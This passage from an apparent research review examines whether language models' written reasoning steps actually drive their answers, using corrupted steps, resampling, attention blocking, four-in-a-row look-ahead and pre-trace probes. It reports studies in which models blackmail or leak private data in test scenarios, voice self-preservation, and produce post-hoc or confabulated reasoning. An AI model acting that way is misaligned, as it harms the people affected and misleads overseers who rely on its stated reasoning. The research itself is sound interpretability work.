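For the first two models, a step has more effect when the task is harder for them. The columns are not quite comparable, because the corruptions on GSM8K changed numbers or operators, while those on the other two sets mostly asserted something false. But the pattern holds when the type of corruption is kept the same. With numerical errors, Gemma's rate rises from 3.9 per cent on GSM8K to 64.5 per cent on the multistep arithmetic in BBH. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, its rate ranges from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent on questions about global facts.

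Unlike the other models, the reasoning model in the last row rarely follows errors, and it does so less often on MMLU than on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute this to checking behavior the model learned in training, and partly to their own filter, which kept only its longer traces. This row matters most here because most stated sub-goals of interest come from reasoning models, but it also has the least data.

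The labels also need care. Human annotators who checked a random sample found error propagation in 24 per cent of the BBH cases, compared with 44 per cent in the original labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with 15 per cent on MMLU and none on GSM8K, but the differences shrank. The distinction between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. The share of bypass among continuations that did not follow the error ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent, depending on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions. An evaluator can therefore trust a count of followed errors far more than a claim that the model ignored a sub-goal without noticing the change.

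Corruption can also confuse the model, especially on a hard problem, so the evaluator still needs a paraphrase of the sub-goal as a control. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested harmless changes, such as paraphrases, alongside errors and random characters, and found that a change of style alone can impair recovery.

Taken together, these results and the True-Thinking Score don't clearly show that decorative steps are simply what models produce on easy problems. If that were so, larger models should have more decorative steps, because they should find MATH easier, but Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer. The two studies also differ on where in the trace steps matter most. Later steps tend to have higher True-Thinking Scores, whereas in Jia and Mu's data errors placed a quarter of the way through had the most effect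 (33.5 per cent propagated, against 22.5 per cent at three quarters). The different methods probably explain much of this. Forced answering favours steps close to the answer, while continuation favours steps that have a lot of work after them, as most sub-goals do.

### When the edit changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a study from Brown University, raise a deeper objection to corrupted traces. Their claim is that measuring the effect of a written step can alter that effect. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to add three-digit numbers step by step, and standardised the traces so that only the numbers differed. For 111 + 435, the relevant part is

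111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

The number 511 appears twice, first as a result and then as the start of the next sum. The researchers changed the second 511 to 611. A model that relies on that number should then write 641, which happened in 21.1 per cent of 256 traces. When they changed only the first 511, the following sum changed in 9.4 per cent of traces. When they changed both, the following sum changed in every trace.

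An evaluator who tried only the first of these edits would conclude that the model mostly ignores its own intermediate results. The third edit shows that the model relies on them completely as long as they agree with each other. It seems to stop relying on an edited number when that number contradicts a neighbouring one.

To test this explanation, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how it draws information from earlier tokens, during ordinary, unedited additions. They then forced the model to use those patterns while it processed an edited trace, and it followed the edit 73.3 per cent of the time. Patterns recorded from edited traces gave only 14.7 per cent, so forcing the patterns was not enough to produce the effect. In an ordinary run, then, the model takes the number from the trace, but it gets it from elsewhere once it detects that something is wrong.

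They also let the model write freely after an edit and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 44 of them and followed it to a wrong answer in two. In eight, it reasoned with the wrong number but still gave the right answer, and in six it added a step that cancelled the error. For example, after an edit turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500, the model wrote "− 325" and reached the correct total of 427. This is a very clear case of post-hoc narration, because nothing in the problem suggests subtracting 325 unless the total is already known.

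The 44 corrections are harder to interpret. The model may have detected a faulty sum, or it may have detected that the trace no longer led to the answer it had already formed. One older measure counts a trace as unfaithful whenever the model reaches its original answer despite an inserted mistake. Kang and colleagues object that this treats a careful correction as evidence that the reasoning did not matter.

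The experiment covers only addition, which the researchers chose because the model can often do it without a written trace, and the effect of the attention patterns is clearest for one step. If the model could not solve a problem without a trace, it would have no correct total to return to. The researchers suspect that the effect persists on harder tasks because each step is still easy, but they did not test this. The study does establish an asymmetry in what edits can show. A model that ignores an edited sub-goal may still have been guided by the original. Following the edit is better evidence that stated sub-goals guide the model, though an edit can also activate a route that the model does not normally use.

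Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar problem in longer and less tidy traces. In scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or expose private information, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Some were off-policy sentences, which the researchers wrote or took from another trace and which the model would probably not have written at that point. Others were on-policy sentences, which the model itself produced when it rewrote the passage. Off-policy sentences changed the final decision very little on average, while on-policy sentences with the same kind of content had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the blackmail.

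In the blackmail scenario, the text immediately after the insertion showed a change of plan in 64.7 per cent of cases with handwritten sentences and in nearly the same share, 67.4 per cent, with on-policy ones. It seems that the model often followed the handwritten sentence briefly and then returned to its earlier plan. An evaluator who replaces "make 8" with her own "make 2" should therefore record the next few steps as well as the final answer, since either alone could mislead her.

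### Resampling from the sub-goal

Resampling avoids foreign text altogether. The evaluator cuts the trace just before the sub-goal and lets the model write the rest many times. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times for every sentence in their 20 traces. They kept the continuations whose first new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their answers with those of continuations that retained the original. (To compare meanings, they converted the sentences into vectors and required a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median in their data.) They call the resulting measure counterfactual importance:

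importance = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to the other. Suppose that half the continuations are correct when "make 8" is replaced, and 90 per cent are correct when it stays. Then

0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats,

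a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The direction matters, because swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37. The measure also doesn't distinguish help from harm. A sentence that lowered the success rate from 50 to 10 per cent would score 0.51 too, so the evaluator needs to report the success rates next to it.

With resampling, sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty (a category that includes backtracking) now rank as more important than calculations and recalled facts, because the model can continue its reasoning after the removal. If the evaluator removes 5 + 3 = 8 but leaves "make 8", the model will usually write the same sum again, because the earlier text has already determined it. If she removes the sub-goal, the model may go in another direction and never return to that sum. Resampling therefore assigns importance to the step that made the result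 likely, rather than to the step that produced it, as forced answering does.

One of the 20 traces, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, illustrates the difference. The model first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The success rate of the continuations falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, the correct answer. Forced answering doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't converted anything at that point.

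High counterfactual importance is strong evidence against pre-commitment. Both sets of continuations share everything the model computed before the sentence, so if the model had already fixed its answer, or the plan that leads to it, replacing the sentence should make little difference. This doesn't show which part of the sentence caused the change. A single word such as "alternatively" might settle the new direction, and the rest of the sentence could only describe it.

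The evidence for the ranking is still thin. It comes from ten problems chosen because the model's answers to them varied, and a single sentence is most likely to change the result on such problems. It therefore doesn't show how often sub-goals matter on ordinary problems. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern, but on the same ten questions. The plan category is also broader than stated sub-goals, since it includes sentences like "I'll solve this by applying the area formula". The model seldom changes a calculation when it rewrites one, so the scores for calculations rest on fewer and less typical continuations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten continuations.

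A low score may only mean that the model restated the sub-goal a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again each time the content returns, and they call the number of attempts needed to remove it resilience. They then measure importance only in continuations where the content never reappears. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003 on the KL scale), even though a reader would naturally take "my survival takes precedence" as the motive. Sentences that formulated a plan were among the most important. In puzzles, though, the stricter measure can become circular. Any solution through 8 × 4 has to mention making 8, so excluding every continuation that mentions it also excludes that solution.

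Even a sentence with a large effect may be in the trace because of something the model doesn't state. In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong option. The researchers took traces that followed the hint without mentioning it and transplanted their opening sentences into prompts that had no hint. The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model chose the hinted option, and the increase was usually gradual. The written steps carried the hint's influence, but the reasons stated in them were incomplete. The hint also affected revisions, since models that had seen it wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often.

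Resampling can also produce false breakthroughs when the model has a limited number of tokens to finish in. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut traces at increasing lengths, gave two small models 1,024 tokens of reasoning to finish, and looked for the point where at least three of four attempts succeeded. Such a point looks like the moment when the model had its decisive idea. It may equally be the moment when the remaining work became short enough to fit. To separate the two, he compared each result with fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens:

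advantage = success rate after t tokens of trace plus a budget of B − success rate from scratch with a budget of t + B

Among 178 combinations of problem and model, only one showed a large advantage from continuing the earlier reasoning on a problem that a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens couldn't already solve reliably. In all nine cases where the budgets could be matched exactly, continuing still beat starting again, with a median advantage of 0.31. Usually the earlier reasoning saved tokens on problems the model could also solve from scratch. Comparing continuations with and without a sub-goal at the same position largely controls for this saving, because both have about the same amount of work left. An evaluator who tracks success rates from one sentence to the next does need a comparison with fresh attempts, and needs more than four of them, because a model with a true success rate of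 50 per cent gets at least three out of four right 31 per cent of the time.

### Suppressing attention to the sentence

An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also leave the text unchanged and block attention to the sub-goal, as in the causal measure that Lee and colleagues compared with their discourse links. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention in every layer and again recorded how the probabilities of later tokens changed. Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its indirect effects through later sentences, while blocking attention is meant to isolate its direct effect on another sentence. In the base-16 trace, blocking attention linked the model's decision to recheck its first answer (sentence 12) to the discovery that 19 and 20 disagree (sentence 43) and to the eventual explanation (sentence 66).

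The two methods agree only modestly. Their estimates of how sentences affect one another had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces, and Bogdan and colleagues reasonably point out that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. Still, a sub-goal's importance by one method tells us very little about its importance by the other. A third measure, based on how much attention a sentence receives from certain specialised parts of the network, correlated with the resampling results at 0.22.

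Suppression can overstate or understate a sub-goal's influence. Blocking the model's access to a sentence creates a situation that did not occur in training, and this alone may change its predictions. Suppression can also come too late to show the sub-goal's effect. Once the model has written 30 − 25 = 5 as a step towards the sub-goal of making 8, it can continue from the 5, so hiding the sub-goal at that stage changes nothing. Researchers can reduce this second risk by blocking access from the first token after the sub-goal and looking first at the steps that immediately follow.

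### Planning or copying

A model can follow a corrupted step without planning. When Kang and colleagues changed a number that the model only had to repeat at the start of the next sum, it repeated the altered number every time. Many of the false statements that Jia and Mu inserted just gave a wrong answer, which a model can adopt by copying.

Changing a stated result tests something different from changing a stated target. If the evaluator changes 30 − 25 = 5 to 30 − 25 = 6 and the model continues with 6 + 3 = 9, the model has used an earlier result. This shows that the trace serves as working memory, but the model's choice of step did not depend on any later step or goal. Planning requires that it does, so the evaluator has to change the target and see whether the model chooses different operations.

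Bogdan and colleagues come closest to this when they estimate how much one sentence raises the probability of another. In a problem about printed page numbers, the plan to count the 4s in the units place made the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" more likely by 0.39. Here a sub-goal leads to a step that serves it, but the two sentences also share their subject and some wording, so repetition could explain part of the increase.

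The Countdown puzzle allows a cleaner version if we replace "make 8" with "make 35" rather than "make 2". Solutions for 8 and 2 can both begin with 30 − 25 = 5 and differ only in the second step. The only way to get 35 from 25, 30 and 3 is to divide 30 by 3 and add the result to 25, so the first operation has to change. The sentence "make 35" doesn't mention division, so the model can't get that step by copying. If the model writes "= 35" after false arithmetic, it has copied the target without planning for it.

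The model might never have written the evaluator's handwritten "make 35" itself, since 35 and 4 do not give 32. Where possible, the evaluator should resample from just before the sub-goal, collect the different sub-goals the model writes, and check whether the first operation changes with them. Continuations without a stated sub-goal show how often the model would have chosen each operation anyway. Unusual numbers are preferable throughout, since the model is less likely to be familiar with worked solutions that use them.

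## Checking whether written look-ahead decides the move

Board games suit this kind of test because models that play them often write out later moves, such as "If I play here, Black has to block there, and then I can play here." An evaluator can record the moves a model considered, work out which first move that look-ahead supports, and compare it with the move the model made. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for thousands of turns in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They concluded that models write out replies and counter-replies but choose their moves almost as if they had not written them.

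### The game and the traces

The game is four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. White and Black take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, pieces do not drop to the bottom of a column. The rules are simple, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023). Those researchers had already modelled how people play the game. Chen and colleagues also wanted a game that is rarer online than chess or Go, because a model might remember good moves in those games instead of working them out.

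Twenty-seven models played in a tournament in which every pair played four games, 1,404 in total. Thirteen models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 full traces in 1,092 games. Two of the 14 are the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, at medium and high reasoning effort.

### From trace to search tree

GPT-5 acted as the judge and converted each trace into a search tree, written as a nested list. Rows and columns count from zero, so (2,4) is the fifth square in the third row. Take this list:

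[[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]]

Here the model considered two first moves, (2,4) and (0,3). It considered two replies to (2,4), at (1,3) and (2,2), and none to (0,3). The tree has a breadth of 2 (the number of first moves) and a depth of 2 plies (a ply is one move by one player).

The judge had to include only moves that the trace explicitly proposed or simulated. A sentence like "White has a piece at (1,3)" describes the board, so it adds nothing to the tree. A simple parser that collected every coordinate found 18.1 per trace, whereas a human annotator found 6.3 moves.

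To check the judge, the researchers compared its trees with 140 that the annotator had transcribed by hand. They used the measure

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (nodes in the larger tree)

and the average was 0.956. The two trees were identical in 75.0 per cent of traces, and where they differed, the median difference was a single node. The judge recovered 97.3 per cent of first moves but only 83.7 per cent of moves at depth 4. It added about as many false nodes as it missed, however, so it did not make the trees look systematically shallower. This seems more reliable than the labelling of sub-goals, probably because a coordinate leaves less room for interpretation than the purpose of a sentence. Each trace had only one human transcription, so it is unclear how closely two people would have agreed.

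### Depth and breadth

The models' written look-ahead was usually shallow. For each model, Chen and colleagues averaged the maximum depths of its trees. These averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78.

Models with larger trees won more often. In a regression that included both breadth and depth, breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025) and depth added nothing detectable (p = 0.82). The regression could easily have missed a modest separate effect of depth, because there were so few models and those that searched more deeply also tended to search more broadly.

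GPT-OSS-120B built larger search trees and won more games at high effort than at medium effort. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that search improves play, since the model's weights were the same in both conditions. But the high setting allows more reasoning of every kind, including reading the board and checking for threats, so the extra search may not have caused the improvement.

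### Four rules for choosing a move

None of this shows how a model uses its tree, so Chen and colleagues fitted four simple decision models, here called rules, that each predict the language model's next move. All four use the same kind of heuristic function, h, which scores a position without looking ahead. It adds up the player's unblocked lines of two, three and four pieces, adds a bonus for pieces near the centre, and subtracts the opponent's total for the same features. The researchers fitted the weights of these features to each language model's choices.

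- The full-tree rule uses minimax. It scores the positions at the ends of the tree and passes the scores back up, taking the highest value where the model is to move and the lowest where the opponent is.
- The myopic rule scores the position immediately after each first move and ignores everything deeper.
- The discount rule mixes the two. The value of a position is (1 − γ) times its own score plus γ times the minimax value of the positions that follow. With γ = 0 it is the myopic rule, and with γ = 1 the full-tree rule.
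- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal first move.

Each rule gives a move of value v a probability proportional to eᵛ. Suppose a trace considers two first moves, A and B. The position after A scores 3 but falls to −2 after the opponent's best reply. The position after B scores 2 and falls to 1 after the best reply. For the no-tree rule, suppose there is one more legal move, C, that also scores 3 but that the trace never mentions.

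| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Discount, γ = 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| Discount, γ = 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Full-tree | −2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| No-tree | 3 | 2 | 0.42 |

Under the discount rule, A is worth 3 − 5γ and B is worth 2 − γ, so the preference switches from A to B as γ rises past 0.25. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 0.73 and the full-tree rule gives it 0.05, so if the language model plays A, the move is strong evidence for the myopic rule over the full-tree rule. The fitting procedure adds up this evidence over all turns.

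The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable trees. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. The rules that used the tree also did better than the no-tree rule, so knowing which first moves a model wrote down helps predict its choice. This helps most with models that consider only a few moves, because choosing which moves to consider is then much of the decision.

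To check whether their procedure could tell the rules apart, Chen and colleagues generated artificial choices with each rule and fitted both rules to them. The procedure identified the full-tree rule in all 13 cases and the myopic rule in 12, failing only for the model with the least data. They also repeated the analysis with a more general heuristic function, in case the original features, which came from research on people, suited only shallow positions. The myopic rule still fitted best overall, but γ, previously near zero for every model, rose to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the example above, a γ of 0.44 makes B the more likely move, with a probability of 0.68. The claim that deeper moves play no part in the choice is therefore too strong for at least that model.

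The name "myopic" can also mislead. The rule scores positions in which the opponent moves next, so if the opponent has an open line of three, the opponent is about to win. Penalizing such lines heavily has much the same effect as looking one ply further. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. A model that avoids a move because it represents the opponent's winning reply is planning, though only a short way ahead.

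### Deleting branches from the trace

A rule can predict a choice without describing how the model made it. To test what the text contributed, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' traces and had each model choose again. Before the deletions, another judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled every paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of each move it mentioned. On 150 paragraphs that humans also labelled, this judge found 98.2 per cent of the moves and gave 97.2 per cent of those the right depth.

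They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise just repeat it. This deletion alone changed at most 2.1 per cent of moves. The table shows how often the move changed after further edits. The figures in brackets are for the same edits to the largest branch about a move the model did not choose.

| Edit | First model | Second model | Third model |
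|---|---|---|---|
| Whole branch deleted | 32.0% (1.2%) | 38.8% (0.0%) | 60.2% (0.4%) |
| Depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1% (2.1%) | 2.5% (0.0%) | 4.5% (1.7%) |
| Depth-2 paragraphs restored too | 3.7% (1.7%) | 2.1% (0.0%) | 2.4% (1.7%) |

The first row is strong evidence that the trace affects the choice, because deleting an equally complete branch about another move had almost no effect. With the whole branch deleted, the first two models still made the same move in more than 60 per cent of turns, and the third did so in about 40 per cent. They still had the board and the opening paragraphs, which often include a check for threats, so they may have found the move again, or they may have chosen it independently of the branch.

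The second row is the main evidence against deep look-ahead. When only the depth-1 paragraphs were restored, all three models kept their original move in over 95 per cent of turns.

The last step, shown in the third row, restores less text than it seems to. The researchers restored a paragraph only if all the moves it mentioned were at depth 1 or, in the last step, all at depth 2. They therefore left out paragraphs that mix the two depths, such as "if I play here, Black blocks there", and anything at depth 3 or beyond. The last step shows that isolated remarks about the opponent's replies add almost nothing, but it does not restore the sequences of moves that make up deep look-ahead.

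### How deep search could still matter

Suppose that a trace contains these two paragraphs, invented for illustration:

> If I play (1,4), Black must block at (1,5), and then (2,4) gives me two ways to win. So (1,4) is very strong.

The first paragraph mentions moves at three depths, so it stays deleted. The second mentions only the first move, so it is restored, along with the search's verdict. If the model now plays (1,4), the deeper moves had no effect at the moment of choice, but they may have been the reason for the verdict. Paragraphs that compare several candidates raise the same problem, because they often state which move is best and count as depth 1 if they mention only first moves.

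The test also closed the model's reasoning and made it answer immediately in at most 64 tokens, so it has the same weakness as deleting parts of a finished mathematical trace. To test the verdict itself, an evaluator would have to let the model continue reasoning from the point where the look-ahead began.

Restoring a depth-1 paragraph also puts the name of the move back into the trace, and that alone may be enough to make the model choose it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) provides evidence for this from chess. Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B 50 endgame puzzles, some with short explanations in which GPT-4.1-mini argued for a move it had chosen. Qwen ranked GPT's move first in 8 per cent of puzzles without an explanation, 50 per cent with one, and 12 per cent when everything that identified the move was masked, so most of the effect came from naming the move.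 The explanations came from a different model, so the result does not carry over directly, but the pruning experiment needs a condition that restores the move's coordinates without any evaluation.

The comparison of the four rules partly answers the objection about verdicts. If the verdicts summed up a deep search, the moves should agree with minimax values, and the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better, but it predicted them worse for every model.

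That comparison also has a weakness, because the trees are uneven. The 140 hand-made trees contain 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so most candidates have no written reply. If the trace in the earlier example had given a reply to A but none to B, the full-tree rule would compare −2 with 2, and B would look better partly because its reply is missing. Models presumably write more replies to the moves they are likely to play, so the full-tree rule could penalise those moves. Scaling threats by whose turn it is may correct some of this. The test with artificial choices can't reveal the problem, because it uses the same trees and the same rule.

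Look-ahead in one branch can also suggest the first move of another. A model might write "after A, Black wins at (2,5), so I should take (2,5) myself". Here a future move clearly decided the present one, yet the tree lists (2,5) as just another candidate, and the myopic rule scores it highly because it blocks a threat. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) describes a related advantage of searching in text, that a model can draw on its whole search so far. An evaluator could look for such cases with *ReJump*, a related method that records the order in which a trace visits the nodes of its tree. If moves that first appear as replies often become the chosen move, the models use more of their look-ahead than the four rules can detect.

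### Comparison with human players

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people plan 4 to 6 plies ahead in the same game, well beyond the models' average of 1.78. They had no human traces to read, so they fitted a search model to people's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the sequence of best moves in the tree that the fitted model built. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference in method, and there are good reasons to think it inflates the gap.

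The depth estimate of 4 to 6 contradicts the players' own reports and is higher than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that their model plans the first few moves concretely and later ones more loosely. It also stops its search at a random point, so it often continues after its decision is no longer likely to change, and a version that stops sooner gives a lower depth. A fairer comparison would measure people's depth from what they say while thinking aloud, or infer language models' depth from their moves alone. The second approach could also detect look-ahead that a language model does in its activations but doesn't write down.

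There is better evidence that depth matters to human skill. Thirty people played the game over five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose as they improved. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points of the average 90-point gain in Elo, a measure of playing strength, to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Chen and colleagues' claim that human expertise rests mainly on deeper search is therefore stronger than these figures support. In another experiment, people planned more deeply when they had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, but did not play better.

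Beginners seem to look only one step ahead in most games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play tic-tac-toe and 40 unfamiliar games, each only once. They compared two models of how people chose their 9,892 moves. One looked a single step ahead and scored how far each move advanced the player's goal and blocked the opponent's. The other searched about five steps ahead and scored positions in a more elaborate way. The one-step model best explained play in 37 of the 41 games, though deeper versions of it did about as well late in a game, when fewer moves are left to consider.

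If the language models had little experience of four-in-a-row, as Chen and colleagues hoped, novices are the more suitable comparison, and the two groups' choices then look alike. Chen and colleagues still see a difference, because flat search saves a human novice effort, whereas the models write out deeper moves and then don't use them. They suggest that this unused look-ahead persists because the models are under too little pressure to save computation. That may be right, but the human players might also have imagined deeper moves that didn't affect their choices, and only the models' unused look-ahead is visible.

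### Why a model might ignore its own look-ahead

Chen and colleagues point out that ignoring deep look-ahead may be sensible. A model has to keep track of the board in text, and its predicted positions may become less reliable with every ply. If, hypothetically, it updated the board correctly 80 per cent of the time, it would have the right position after four plies only 41 per cent of the time. A policy that relied on such positions could do worse than one that ignored them. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the attention mechanism may be poor at passing values back through a tree spread over a long text, or that the models may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. An evaluator could begin to separate these explanations by inserting a correct board after each simulated move. If γ rose, unreliable positions were probably at least part of the reason the model ignored deep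 look-ahead.

Picking actions by a step-by-step score can fail even when it is a sensible policy. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that in some environments every such policy achieves nothing, while one step of look-ahead achieves the best possible result. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and shows only that such cases exist, so it does not establish how often a model would meet one.

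All the traces in the study by Chen and colleagues come from a single game, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Work on chess suggests that the result could depend on how a model is trained. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Reasoning Through Chess*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to give only the best move in a position, then applied reinforcement learning. The model played well, but its reasoning became inconsistent with the moves it chose. When they trained it instead on the best line of play, four to six plies long, it played about as well and its reasoning agreed with its moves. This agreement does not show that the written line decided the move. The two chess models would still be a good next test for the four rules, since a higher γ in the second model would suggest that practice in writing out whole lines also teaches a model to use them.

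## Checking whether the answer was settled before the sub-goals were written

Comparing a model's written search with its move can't show when the model chose the move. A model that chose before writing its first coordinate could look just as myopic as one that compared candidates in the text and ignored the replies. Similarly, "make 8" in the Countdown trace may be narration if the answer came first. An evaluator who can record the model's activations can look at those from before the trace begins for signs that the model has already chosen its answer.

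### How to look for an early answer

The evaluator has the model solve many problems and records its activations at the last token of each prompt. She then trains a probe to predict the model's eventual answer from these activations. The label has to be the model's own answer, right or wrong, because a probe trained to predict the correct answer would partly measure how good the model is at the task.

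A Countdown solution is a whole expression, which is too much for a small classifier to predict, so the probe should predict a feature with only a few possible values, such as the last operation. In the trace with 25, 30, 3 and 4, the abandoned attempt (29 + 3) ends in an addition and the final solution (8 × 4) in a multiplication. If the probe gives multiplication a probability of 95 per cent before the first word, and that probability holds while the model writes "make 29", the first sub-goal looks like narration. If the probe gives addition the higher probability at first and switches to multiplication around "Drop that", the revision probably reflects a real change of plan.

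The activations at that first point contain only information from the prompt, so the probe may also have learned a shortcut, such as that solutions tend to end in a multiplication when one of the numbers divides the target. The accuracy of a second classifier that receives only the numbers in the puzzle shows how well such shortcuts work.

Next, the researcher tracks the probe's confidence through the trace and compares it with the forced answer and the judgment of an outside reader. This reader, usually a second language model, sees only the text so far and may reply that the text does not yet point to an answer. If the probe and the forced answer match the final answer long before the reader can identify it, the model has an answer that the text does not yet reveal. If all three improve together, the answer is probably emerging with the text.

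Finally, she steers the activations to find out whether the model uses what the probe reads. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest direction is the difference between two averages,

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

where μ(yes) is the average activation before traces that end in "yes", and μ(no) the average before those that end in "no". She adds a multiple of it while the model writes, so that an activation x becomes x + αw, with α setting the strength and the sign setting the direction. A random direction of the same size serves as the control. Any strong push can damage a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions will change about half of its answers.

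### What the first activations contain

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applied this procedure to five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. The models had to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few facts about the order of three objects. The probe read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

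The researchers scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was about 0.99 or higher for anachronisms and social norms, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for the logic problems.

Reasoning models can show the same pattern. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) examined whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. On the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks, the AUC before the first word of the trace was above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the other. It dipped about 5 per cent of the way into the trace and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the trace more than 80 per cent of the time, so the prediction changed in up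 to a fifth of cases.

Tool use is a favourable case for an early probe, though. Some prompts in When2Call list no tools, and BFCL includes requests that none of the listed tools fit. A probe could do well by detecting this mismatch, which is a reason for not calling a tool but is not yet a decision. Multiple-choice questions also make early answers easier, because the prompt already contains the candidate answers, unlike a Countdown prompt. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* presents evidence from three model families that the activations just after each option indicate how correct the model takes it to be.

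### Pushing the answer the other way

When Cox and colleagues used the probe's direction to steer their models away from correct answers, more than half of the answers flipped. The flip rate for random directions also levelled off at around half, so that figure means little by itself. But the probe's direction was more effective than random directions in every case, and by a wide margin in the two largest models.

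Two kinds of error stood out in the traces that led to the new answers. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, one model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, one model equated it with whistleblowing and answered yes.

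Confabulation suggests that the steered answer influences the text, while non-entailment suggests that it can bypass the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox's earlier account of this work, these two categories made up 65 of one model's 69 flipped answers about sport. They made up a smaller share in the larger study. To test their judge, the researchers relabelled a random sample of 200 flipped answers from that study. The original labels put 108 of these in a third category, where the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. In many cases, the steering had evidently just damaged the reasoning.

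A more charitable explanation of confabulation, also considered in the earlier account, is that steering changed what the model represents as true, and the model then reasoned honestly from false facts. The reply there is that a general distortion would rarely produce the right false facts. To defend "De'Aaron Fox scored a bicycle kick", for example, a model has to place a basketball player and a football move in the same sport. This reply is persuasive for flips from "implausible" to "plausible", but weaker in the other direction, where denying almost any fact would support the answer.

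Esakkiraja and colleagues tested 100 decisions per condition and report in their abstract that the share that flipped ranged from 7 to 79 per cent. The results below are for the strongest steering, with the trace switched on.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
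| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so general damage to the model can't explain these results. When a decision did flip, the model often justified the new one in its reasoning trace. For example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, but the steered model reasoned that the user must mean this function and set the volume to 100. Two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the 62 decisions that flipped towards a tool call in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of those 58, the model had made up facts, settings or user intentions.

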